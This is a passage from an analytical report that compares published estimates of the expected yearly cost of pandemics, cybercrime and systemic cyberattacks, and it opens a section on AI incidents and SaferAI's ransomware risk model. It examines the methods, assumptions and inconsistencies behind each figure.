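- They estimated lost output from a line fitted through five past epidemics, on which the yearly loss is 2.09 × i^0.46 percent of world GDP for an epidemic of intensity i.
- They set the loss from closed schools, measured in future earnings, at 10/13.8 of the output loss, the ratio they found for COVID-19.

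The estimated cost of pandemics is $712 billion a year, made up of $519 billion for deaths, $112 billion for lost output and $81 billion for lost schooling. The output estimate is probably too low for a pandemic like COVID-19. It gives a loss of about 1.2% of world GDP a year for an epidemic of that intensity, but the actual loss was about 3.6%.

The $712 billion isn't directly comparable with the other yearly figures because it is the constant yearly payment equivalent to a stream of losses that grows as the world gets richer. The conversion multiplies the first year's expected loss by r/(r − y), where r is the discount rate (4%) and y is the growth of income per person (1.6%). This factor is 1.67, so the first year's expected loss is about $427 billion. A 2% discount rate would raise the factor to 5 and the published figure to $2.1 trillion, the top of the paper's range, even though the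 modeled pandemics are the same.

Dividing the first year's loss from deaths by $1.3 million gives about 240,000 expected deaths a year, a figure they don't state.

| Estimate | Diseases | Expected deaths a year | Lost output a year | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Turabi and Saynisch | Rate taken from influenza | Not counted | $60 billion | $60 billion a year |
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | 720,000 | $80 billion | $500 billion a year |
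| Glennerster and colleagues | All in the Marani record | About 240,000 | $67 billion | $712 billion a year |
| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza, new coronaviruses | 2.5 million | Not counted | Deaths only |
| Lloyd's | One hypothetical pandemic | Not counted | $79 billion | $396 billion over five years |

The estimates are in dollars from different years between 2013 and 2024, and adjusting for inflation could change a figure by about a third. The Lloyd's release defines its probabilities over five years, so the table divides the expected loss by five. If those probabilities were yearly, the figure would be five times higher. The solar storm and cyber scenarios have the same ambiguity.

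All four estimates of lost output are between $60 billion and $80 billion a year. This range can be compared with the solar storm estimates, which also leave out deaths. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since Fan and colleagues took their $80 billion from earlier studies that include the World Bank's. The other estimates also rest on very different inputs. El Turabi and Saynisch multiply a 3% chance by $2 trillion, while Lloyd's multiplies a chance of about 0.6% a year by $13.6 trillion. Combining the 2% to 3% chance from Madhav and colleagues with the actual output cost of COVID-19 would give $280 billion to $410 billion a year.

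### How the price of a death moves the total

To put a dollar value on deaths, analysts start from the payment people accept for taking small risks. Suppose people will take an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for $130. Ten thousand such people would together accept $1.3 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and they estimate it from questionnaires or from the extra pay in dangerous jobs.

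Fan and colleagues' estimate of the yearly loss rose from $80 billion to $500 billion when they included deaths. That implies an average value of about $580,000 per death, less than half the figure Glennerster and colleagues use. The difference is probably due to where the deaths occur. The value rises with income because people with higher incomes accept less risk for a given sum, and only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths are in high-income countries. Glennerster and colleagues used one global average from a study that puts the American value at $7.2 million.

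Other global averages are higher. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a protocol for World Health Organization (WHO) member states, gives an average of 3.76 million international dollars for 2024. International dollars adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, so the average would be smaller in ordinary dollars. The last row of the table is an upper limit because it treats the two units as equal.

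| Price per death | 240,000 deaths a year | 720,000 deaths a year | 2.5 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $580,000 | $140 billion | $420 billion | $1.45 trillion |
| $1.3 million | $310 billion | $940 billion | $3.25 trillion |
| $3.76 million | $900 billion | $2.7 trillion | $9.4 trillion |

The highest yearly cost in the table is 67 times the lowest. The death estimates differ by a factor of about 10 and the prices per death by a factor of 6.5. Raising the price by $100,000 adds $24 billion a year to the cost under the lowest death estimate and $250 billion under the highest, so a disagreement about price matters much more when the expected number of deaths is high.

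Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is controversial, particularly in how the value placed on a death depends on income and age. Valuing deaths at local incomes makes the estimated loss small for a pandemic that mostly kills poor people, and leaving deaths out makes it smaller still. Leaving them out can miss much of the loss. *Global health 2050*, a Lancet Commission report, values the welfare loss from COVID-19 at 39% of a year's world income, while the output shortfall was about 14% of world GDP.

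Putting a monetary value on deaths also changes which pandemics matter most. On the fitted line that Glennerster and colleagues use, an epidemic ten times as deadly causes only 2.9 times as much lost output, because a moderate pandemic already keeps people at home. Removing the upper limit on an epidemic's deadliness raises their estimate of lost output from $112 billion to $118 billion, but it raises the loss from deaths from $519 billion to $1,283 billion. A finance ministry that counts only GDP should therefore worry most about another pandemic like COVID-19, but counting deaths should shift its main concern to much deadlier ones.

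### Frequency and the range of diseases

The longer list of diseases explains only part of the gap in deaths. Madhav and colleagues expect 3.5 times as many deaths as Fan and colleagues, who cover only influenza. Madhav and colleagues' estimate for influenza alone is 2.2 times as high, and adding coronaviruses multiplies the total by another 1.6. Ebola, Marburg and similar fevers add 26,000 deaths a year, about 1%, but they can still be urgent where they strike, mostly in Africa. In June 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, the G20 High-Level Independent Panel (2026) reported that the world still had no standing funds to buy and stockpile countermeasures against the different Ebola species.

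Glennerster and colleagues include every disease in the Marani record and estimate the fewest deaths, because severe epidemics are much rarer on the Marani curve. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 68 million people. Fan and colleagues draw on an insurance model in which a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would kill 21 to 33 million people and has a yearly chance of 0.5% to 1%. On the Marani curve, a pandemic with a 1% yearly chance is roughly as severe as COVID-19, with about 2.5 million deaths for each year it lasts.

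The gap narrows somewhat for the worst events. If the death rate of the 1918 pandemic applied to today's population, about 130 million people would die. Marani and colleagues estimate that such an event happens once in 877 years, while in the simulations a toll that high occurs about once in 200 to 333 years.

Some of the remaining difference arises because Glennerster and colleagues cap intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand per year, the highest credible figure for 1918. They need a cap because the Marani curve has a tail exponent below 1, so its average would otherwise be infinite. Raising the cap to human extinction multiplies their expected deaths by about 2.5, to roughly 600,000 a year, still only a quarter of the simulated average. They may also undercount long pandemics, because their calculation leaves out deaths in the second and third years if the Marani data list each epidemic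 only in the year it began.

### What four centuries of records can show

The historical record is good evidence that epidemic sizes are very uneven. Marani and colleagues found that the distribution of sizes had the same shape across diseases as different as plague and influenza, and this held when they varied the old death counts by half. The record also shows that the rate of new epidemics changes over time. Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of a 1918-scale event has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% since 1600.

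The data can't show whether the historical distribution of epidemic severity still applies, because Marani and colleagues excluded everything after 1945. Antibiotics now stop most plague outbreaks from growing, and vaccines can end a viral pandemic early, but an infected traveller can now reach another continent before showing symptoms. Glennerster and colleagues assume that modern conditions change only how often epidemics occur, not the proportion that become severe. Better medicine would probably change both. All of these estimates also omit HIV. Marani and colleagues left it out because it is still active, and Madhav and colleagues don't model slow pandemics that become endemic. Their model also excludes laboratory accidents and deliberate releases.

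Researchers also disagree about whether outbreaks are becoming more frequent. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic like 1918 would recur every 292 years instead of every 877. They base the tripling on a 2008 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that outbreaks became more frequent between 1940 and 2000. Madhav and colleagues cite later work in which spillovers of certain dangerous viruses from animals grow exponentially. But Bell, von Agris and colleagues point out in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) that the outbreaks in the Jones study peaked in the 1980s and then declined, and that laboratories now detect infections they would once have missed. They also object to a rival estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year because including the 1918 influenza raises it almost tenfold.

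The detection argument seems right for small outbreaks. It is weaker for large pandemics, since nobody would have overlooked 10 million deaths in 1950. But because better detection may explain the rising count of small outbreaks, that rise is weak evidence that large pandemics are becoming more common. Glennerster and colleagues note that the overall rate of epidemics in the past 20 years is low by historical standards. The objection to including 1918 is less persuasive. That pandemic does dominate the average, but this is normal for a heavy-tailed distribution, and dropping it would bias the estimate downward, as in the earlier earthquake example.

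### Preparedness across the range of estimates

Some spending is worthwhile on any of these estimates. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on public health systems, research and the WHO. Even if the expected loss is $60 billion a year, excluding deaths, this spending would break even by reducing losses by 7.5%.

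Glennerster and colleagues propose spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies, enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new pandemic. Without the program, governments would build factories as fast as they could once the pandemic began, but they would reach 70% about seven months later than with it. Vaccinating earlier avoids an expected $539 billion of losses, in present value, in the next pandemic alone. Subtracting the program's extra net cost of $35 billion leaves a gain of $504 billion.

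The gain per dollar falls as the program grows. Half the capacity costs $30 billion up front and gains $303 billion. A second $30 billion raises the gain by about $200 billion, and a further $53 billion raises it by about $200 billion more.

The program would still pay for itself if pandemics were nearly 20 times rarer than the researchers assume. They use the lowest of the three estimates of deaths, so either of the others would increase the gain. They report that the program also pays for itself on economic grounds alone, with deaths valued at zero. Linear extrapolation from their figures gives a gain of about $50 billion in that case, a tenth of the headline estimate. The calculation also assumes that production speed is the main obstacle, as it was with COVID-19. The team allows a 20% chance that no vaccine works, and assumes that vaccines could still prevent half of the remaining harm.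 They also assume that someone keeps the spare factories running for decades, but at the time of their study companies were already closing some of the capacity built for COVID-19.

Whether larger budgets are justified depends on which estimate one accepts. The G20 High-Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) calls for at least $15 billion a year in international finance and for each country to spend 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP. REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that re-examines the case for pandemic spending, reports in its own *Closing the Deal* (2026) that an earlier report by the panel put the additional public need at $34 billion a year or more.

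About 0.1% to 0.2% of world GDP is $96 billion to $190 billion a year. That is more than the $60 billion to $80 billion of expected output loss, so on those estimates the spending could not pay for itself through GDP even if it prevented every pandemic. If losses also include schooling and 240,000 deaths a year valued at $1.3 million each, the spending would have to prevent 22% to 45% of all losses to break even. With 2.5 million deaths a year at the same value, it would have to prevent 3% to 6%. Some of the money would also improve ordinary health care, a benefit that none of these estimates include.

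## Surveys, incident records and modelled attacks: the cost of cyber losses

Published figures for the yearly cost of cybercrime run from under $1 billion for the United States to $22.5 trillion for the world. Cyber losses happen every day, so researchers have far more events to count than for pandemics or solar storms. But many victims never report their losses, and researchers can seldom check the reports they do get.

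The figures also mix two risks. Routine cybercrime consists of millions of separate frauds, thefts and extortions, and its total cost probably changes slowly from year to year. A systemic attack hits thousands of organisations at once because they share software, a network or a supplier. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) describes this second risk as spreading across interdependent systems. Surveys and complaint records mostly measure routine crime, while estimates of systemic attacks come mainly from models.

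### Scaling up a survey

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 adults how much they lost to cybercrime last year. Nearly all of them lost nothing, but one reports losing $1 million. That answer alone adds $1,000 to the average loss per person. In a country of 200 million adults, it adds $200 billion to the national estimate.

Survey estimates of cyber losses are unreliable even if everyone tells the truth. If one adult in 100,000 loses $1 million in a country of 200 million adults, the true average loss is $10 and the national loss is $2 billion. A survey of 1,000 people has a 99% chance of missing every victim, which gives a national estimate of zero, and a 1% chance of including one, which gives an estimate of $200 billion. The average over many surveys would be right, but any single survey would be badly wrong.

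Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, found the same fragility in real surveys. In the US Federal Reserve's 1983 survey of household finances, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion to the estimate of national wealth. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discarded two implausible answers out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, more than tripling it. The FTC's estimates of identity theft were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. These swings probably reflect noise in the surveys more than changes in actual theft.

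Exaggerated and understated losses in surveys don't cancel out. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, but there is no limit to how much they can overstate it. Victims may also be more likely to respond than other people, and if they are five times as likely, the crime looks about five times as common as it is. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up stories, up to half of the reported cases are false.

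Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime surveys of their time. They are right that false answers push estimates up, but small honest samples usually push them down, because they miss the few people with very large losses. It is therefore hard to know whether any one survey's estimate is too high or too low. Their more useful advice is to compare the mean loss with the median, the loss of the middle victim. When the mean is several times the median, a handful of people account for most of the total, and the researcher needs a much larger sample or an extra sample of people likely to have large losses. The Federal Reserve now uses an extra sample to measure wealth, interviewing several hundred very rich households separately.

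### Complaints, claims and incident databases

Counting reported incidents avoids the scaling problem but misses victims who don't report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, mostly from Americans, with losses of $16.6 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses that figure to estimate worldwide losses of $631 billion. It multiplies the reported losses by 3.8, the ratio of world to US GDP, and by 10, because the center's head said in 2016 that only 10% to 12% of victims complained.

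If victims reported 90% of losses, the same calculation would give $70 billion. The true reporting rate is probably much closer to 10%, since British estimates are similar. But people who lose a lot are more likely to complain, so the missing victims probably lost less on average, and multiplying reported losses by 10 overstates the total. Some victims also get their money back after complaining.

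Insurance claims and commercial databases give better information about individual incidents. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US government's cybersecurity agency, compares several of them:

| Dataset | Incidents | Mean loss | Median loss | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetDiligence, US insurance claims, 2017 | 514 | $394,000 | $56,000 | 7 |
| Advisen, as of 2016 | 921 | $7.8 million | $250,000 | 31 |
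| Advisen, as of 2020 | 1,900 | $19.1 million | $196,000 | 97 |
| SAS OpRisk, global | 994 | $40.5 million | $1.9 million | 22 |

Estimates of the average cyber loss differ a hundredfold. Advisen and similar databases mostly record incidents that reached the news or that the law required a company to disclose, so they leave out most small attacks and overstate the typical loss. Firms that buy cyber insurance are also not typical of firms in general. Survey figures depend on which firms are surveyed. The insurer Hiscox recently put the average cost of an incident at $52,000, according to *Cyber-Attacks Cost Organizations $52,000 on Average* (Coker, 2026).

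CISA advises against using the mean to represent cyber losses, because a few extreme incidents determine it. This is sensible advice for describing a typical attack but bad advice for calculating a total or expected loss, which must include those incidents.

KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), a study for the British government, puts the average cost of a significant attack on a UK business at £194,729. It multiplies this average by the number of attacks to estimate a national cost of £14.7 billion a year. But the average is a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of outliers, so multiplying it by the number of attacks does not give their total cost. For example, three attacks that cost £1,000, £10,000 and £1 million have a geometric mean of about £21,500. Three times that is about £65,000, but the actual total is just over £1 million.

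KPMG's total may still be too high, because its cost data come mostly from American incidents in a commercial database. In the UK government's survey, the average cost of a firm's worst harmful breach was £8,260, about a twenty-fourth of KPMG's figure. KPMG rejected those costs for two fair reasons. A sample survey will probably miss the few businesses that suffer enormous losses, and many firms don't track what a breach costs them. The geometric mean biases KPMG's total downward and the choice of incidents biases it upward, but we can't tell from the report which effect is larger.

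### Vendor totals and itemised costs

The largest totals tend to come from companies that sell security. *Cybercrime Is The World’s Third-Largest Economy. AI Attacks And Defends* (Fox, 2026) repeats a comparison that the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures often makes, which ranks cybercrime third among national economies. To rank third, cybercrime would have to exceed the GDP of Germany, which is over $4 trillion. In 2017 the firm projected that cybercrime would cost $6 trillion in 2021. CISA found that projection, and a $3 trillion estimate from Bank of America Merrill Lynch, hard to reconcile with any other global estimate because they were 3 to 10 times higher.

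Outsiders can't check an estimate of total cyber losses without knowing its method, and Lukosiute and colleagues found that several vendors and market research firms don't publish theirs. Estimates can also change suddenly. The security company McAfee lowered its upper estimate of worldwide losses from $1 trillion in 2013 to $575 billion in 2014.

In 2011 the Cabinet Office published a report by Detica, part of the arms company BAE, that put the cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion a year. Of this, £21 billion was losses to companies, mainly from espionage and stolen trade secrets, but there was little evidence for these losses. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the report, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics what was known about the cost.

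*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, lists each crime separately, with a figure for the UK and one for the world, and marks which costs each figure covers and how uncertain it is. It also separates criminals' income, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as lost trust in online banking, and spending on defence. These amounts can differ greatly. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam.

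Anderson and colleagues refused to add up the figures in their table because people would quote the total without its caveats. The total would also depend heavily on the definition of cybercrime. The listed crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software, cost about $3.5 billion a year worldwide, including the banks' countermeasures. Traditional frauds that had moved online, mostly tax and welfare fraud, cost about $150 billion a year. Including these frauds because they are committed online makes the total over 40 times larger.

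*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the group's 2019 update, concluded that about half of all property crime was now online but that the pattern of costs was much the same. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and tax and welfare fraud low hundreds of dollars. Both papers recommend spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. That advice depends on the ratio of defence costs to criminal income, so it would hold even if many of the individual figures were off by a factor of two or three.

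### RAND's value at risk

Some estimates start from everything an attack could damage, without counting actual losses. The best known comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyer (2018) describes the method in *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*. The user finds the value at risk in each country and industry, then estimates what fraction of each kind of asset is exposed to attack, which gives the direct cost. The user then calculates the indirect cost from international input-output tables.

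RAND ran the method with several sets of inputs and got direct costs ranging from $275 billion to $6.6 trillion. Total costs, which include indirect losses, ranged from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, or 1.1% to 32.4% of world GDP. In *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*, Schneier (2018), who advised the project, called it the best attempt he had seen and noted that its results were "all over the map".

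Lukosiute and colleagues treat the calculations as three models:

| RAND model | Source of the exposure figures | Direct cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A study of about 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | Accounts of 4,447 listed companies, with every asset treated as exposed | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 3 | About 900 recorded cyber incidents | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

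Indirect losses bring the total to about three times the direct cost in each model, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the direct inputs. The second model counts every asset, including cornfields, as exposed to hackers. The third takes the share of revenue that firms lost in recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries. This assumes that every company suffered an attack serious enough to be recorded.

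The first two models include no probability of an attack, so their results are closer to the loss if every exposed asset were attacked than to a yearly expected loss. RAND's summary nevertheless calls the range "the global cost of cyber crime", which helps explain why people quote it as a yearly expected loss. These numbers are useful mainly as upper limits, and the two higher ones are too high to constrain a budget.

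### How GovAI reached $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues collected 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and built their own from the sources they trusted most, as a baseline for judging how much AI adds to it. Their total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It covers money stolen or extorted, incident response and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and most lost business.

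About $200 billion of this is the cost to businesses and public bodies, which they scaled up from the UK government's survey of 2,180 businesses:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 43% of firms had a breach × 16% of those suffered harm × £8,260 for the worst incident | $726 per firm |
| × 3, for the firm's other incidents that year | About $2,200 per firm |
| × 1.4 million UK firms with employees | $3.0 billion |
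| × 1.8, to add the public sector | $5.5 billion |
| × 32, the ratio of world to UK GDP | $176 billion, rounded to $200 billion |

The weakest step is the multiplication by 3. The survey covers only the cost of each firm's worst incident, but the average firm that reports breaches has about 20 a year. The global figure would be about $59 billion if the worst incident were the only costly one, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad. Lukosiute and colleagues chose 3 because the worst incident in a year probably accounts for much of the damage. That is a reasonable guess, but the possible values of the multiplier cover a wider range than the published interval for the whole estimate.

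Losses to individuals account for a further $200 billion. This estimate comes from a 2020 survey in which Breen and colleagues asked about 10,000 Americans, in plain language, about six kinds of cybercrime. The prevalence and average losses they found imply a loss of $49 per adult. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted this for inflation, for crimes the survey didn't cover, and for the size of the US and world economies. After these adjustments, each dollar that one respondent reported losing adds about $420,000 to the global figure, so a single false claim of $500,000 would double the estimate. The survey has the same weakness as the example above, even though its sample was ten times the size.

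This part of the estimate also uses inconsistent figures for the share of cybercrime that the six crimes cover. The table of inputs lists 14%, the figure for 2024, but the formula divides by 30%, the figure for 2019. Using 14% would raise the loss from about $207 billion to about $444 billion and the overall total to roughly $740 billion, which is still inside the published interval.

The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market research firms estimate that yearly spending on cybersecurity is $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that half of it goes to prevention and half to cleaning up after attacks, a cost they have already counted.

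The 90% interval seems to come from judgement rather than a calculation that combines these uncertainties. The $500 billion figure is still the best available for routine cybercrime, because every step is visible and readers can replace the ones they doubt. The method is better at ruling out extreme figures than at giving an exact one. A yearly cost of $10 billion is too low, since the FBI alone receives complaints of losses totalling more than that, and $10 trillion would require losses per firm and per person far above any in the surveys.

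Before it extends its estimate to the public sector and the world, the GovAI method implies that cybercrime costs British businesses about £2.4 billion a year, a sixth of the £14.7 billion in the KPMG report. Both teams took the frequency of harmful attacks from the same government survey, so the gap comes almost entirely from their estimates of the cost per attack.

### Modelling an attack on a whole sector

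None of these totals gives the loss from a single attack on shared infrastructure. Researchers use scenarios to estimate that loss, as they do for solar storms. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, an article in the magazine of the American Academy of Actuaries, summarizes his work with Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco, which analyzes six such attacks with one model.

The model is a dynamic version of the input-output method. It starts with the share of a sector's output that an attack disables, then calculates how the shortage spreads to the sectors that depend on it while capacity gradually returns. Suppose an industry produces $5 billion a day and an attack disables a fifth of it, so the first day's loss is $1 billion. If half of the missing capacity returns each day, the losses add up to $2 billion. If only a twentieth returns each day, the same attack causes $20 billion in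 losses.

| Modelled attack | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Outage at a major cloud provider | $0.54–1.26 billion |
| Attack on internet backbone providers | $1.5 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6–34.8 billion |
| Attack on city governments' systems | $23.3 billion |
| Coordinated attack on several sectors | $24.2–47.1 billion |

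Eling attributes the tenfold range in hospital losses to uncertainty about how quickly hospitals would recover. But he estimates that recovery would take two to three weeks, a difference that could change the loss by only about half if his other assumptions stayed fixed. Most of the range probably comes from the assumed share of hospital services that would stop working, which he mentions elsewhere as a second source of uncertainty.

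The figures for cloud and internet outages are surprisingly low. They may be understated because the model measures how much firms depend on internet access by what they pay for it, which is little compared with what they would lose without it. A Lloyd's study listed in CISA's review estimates losses of $2.8 billion to $23.8 billion from cloud outages in the United States lasting from half a day to 11 days. The lowest of those estimates is more than twice Eling's highest. Input-output models usually overstate losses, but they can understate the loss when a cheap but essential service fails.

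### Modelled catastrophes and recorded ones

NotPetya is the standard example of a real systemic attack. *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that the Russian malware struck Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and hit tens of thousands of companies, costing some of them hundreds of millions of dollars each. A victimisation survey would be unlikely to pick up the few companies with such large losses, and Anderson's group was unsure whether to count them as victims of crime, since a state released the malware. A month earlier, the WannaCry ransomware had spread to 150 countries and cost around $8 billion, by an estimate that Eling cites.

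Johansmeyer (2024), in *Surprising Stats*, puts the combined cost of two state attacks in 2017, presumably the same two, at $16.7 billion, about a fifth of the damage from Hurricane Ida. Failures can also spread widely without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. The full cost was higher, because that estimate excludes smaller firms and most of the rest of the world.

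| Event | Loss | Area |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft |
| Two state attacks, 2017 | $16.7 billion | World |
| Eling's costliest scenario | $62.1 billion | United States |
| Lloyd's attack on the power grid, 2015 study | $243 billion to $1.02 trillion | United States |
| Lloyd's attack on a payments system | $3.5 trillion | World |

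Eling's scenarios are within about an order of magnitude of the real events, while the Lloyd's scenarios are far above them. The payments attack would cost 11 times the $310 billion total for all the cyber catastrophes in the War on the Rocks tally, which covers 25 years. CISA notes that insurers make their scenarios extreme on purpose, to show how losses could accumulate, and says a cost-benefit analysis can't be based on these scenarios alone.

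Johansmeyer argues that alarming projections overstate the risk, since no cyberattack since 2007 has caused an above-average loss. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when a few events account for most of the losses, nearly all events fall below the average and long runs without an above-average loss are normal. The record is also rough. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a presentation on a similar count of losses since 1998, relies on publicly reported estimates and insured losses. If the $120 billion recorded for 2003 came from the security companies of the time, it may be too high.

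Another reason history is a poor guide to future attacks is that attackers, unlike storms, choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve. CISA therefore considers past frequencies an unsound basis for predicting major attacks, though it adds that models of attackers' intentions are at least as hard to justify.

Governments often don't collect figures on cyber losses. When the British MP Graeme Downie asked several departments what incidents linked to Russia had cost the country, ministers had no estimates (Martin, 2026, *Russian cyberattacks against UK are 'Putin Tax' costing $3.3 billion, says lawmaker*). Downie's own report estimates a minimum cost of £2 billion to £2.5 billion a year, using a method he describes as limited. It also includes modelling by the risk analytics firm CyberCube, which gives a 1-in-20 chance of a £3.3 billion cyber loss, according to *Graeme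 Downie MP's 'Putin Tax'* (2026). If those odds are yearly, losses of that size or more add at least £165 million a year to the expected loss. Few modelled attacks come with a probability, and without one their losses can't be compared with those from routine crime.

The Lloyd's payments scenario has a probability of about 4%. Its expected loss is $28 billion a year if that probability covers five years, and $140 billion if it is annual. These figures are 2 to 11 times the yearly average for recorded cyber catastrophes of every kind, but even the higher one is less than a third of GovAI's $500 billion for routine crime.

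The absence of any such attack so far is only weak evidence about which reading is closer. The chance of seeing none in 25 years would be 82% if the yearly chance were 0.8%, and still 36% if it were 4%.

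## Incident records and expert judgement: the cost of AI failures and misuse

Researchers who study cyber losses have 25 years of large events to work from. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, and its well-documented failures are far smaller than the catastrophes that worry analysts most. Estimates of expected loss from AI therefore rest mainly on expert judgement. They range from about $100 million a year for one type of ransomware attack, before counting any help from AI, to the trillions of dollars a year implied by estimated probabilities of human extinction.

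### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs, collects press reports of harm involving AI systems. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. An entry describes what happened and who was involved, but it doesn't have to put a sum on the loss, and many harms have no obvious price. A wrongful arrest after a false face match and a multimillion-dollar fraud each add one to the total.

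Where a dollar figure exists, it is often unclear how much of the loss AI caused. Three well-known cases show the problem:

- In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and then transferred the money. Criminals ran similar frauds by email long before deepfakes.
- In 2021 the property company Zillow wrote off $304 million on houses it had bought with the help of a pricing algorithm, but managers chose how many houses to buy.
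- In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. The money went from a company to authors and publishers, so it is a cost to Anthropic but not a loss of that size to the economy.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, conclude that reports of AI incidents are still too scarce for reliable statistics and may be a poor guide to how newer models will behave. They describe a much larger dataset that Rodriguez and colleagues used, which covers more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI. Rodriguez's team looked for the steps that consume at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and measured how much cheaper AI makes them. The results help defenders decide what to protect, but they measure attackers' savings, which can't be converted into victims' losses without further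 assumptions.

Incident records also can't include what has not happened yet. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 20%, four years without one would still occur 41% of the time. If the catastrophe cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year, yet the record so far would look the same as if the risk were zero. Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years limits how common they can be. But this limits only the rate without AI, not how much AI would raise it.

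### SaferAI's ransomware estimate

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tries to work around the missing data by splitting each risk into smaller questions that experts can answer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they estimate how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They first estimate these factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, then consider how AI would change them.

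Their most detailed example covers criminal gangs of about ten people that break into firms with 75 to 250 employees. A gang gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies the firm's files, encrypts them and demands a ransom.

| Factor, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
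| Damage per successful attack | $350,000 | $815,000 | $1.9 million |

Murray and colleagues multiply the middle column and round slightly:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Few of these inputs are direct counts. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers start by assuming there are about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its makers and carry out the attacks. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, and that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size. Of the remaining 80, they assume that 40% both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves nine or ten gangs.

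The number of attempts is harder to estimate, since failed attacks rarely become public. The researchers estimate it in three ways, getting 150, 350 and 400. They settle on 200, giving more weight to the lowest figure, which is based on how much work ten people can do. The other two figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the model's high value.

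The figure of 350 also depends on what an affiliate is. LockBit, once the largest ransomware group, hit about 2,500 victims over four years with about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. The calculation treats each affiliate as one person in a gang of ten, but when the researchers count gangs, they treat each affiliate as a whole gang. If an affiliate is a whole gang, the same records imply only about 55 attempts per gang per year, below the model's low value. Court cases give some support to treating an affiliate as one person, since two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from about 55 to 625 attempts.

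The success rate is the product of the probabilities of nine steps. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its software, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on up to encrypting the files. Each estimate looks reasonable, but small errors in the same direction compound. If all nine probabilities were a tenth higher, the success rate would more than double, to 15%.

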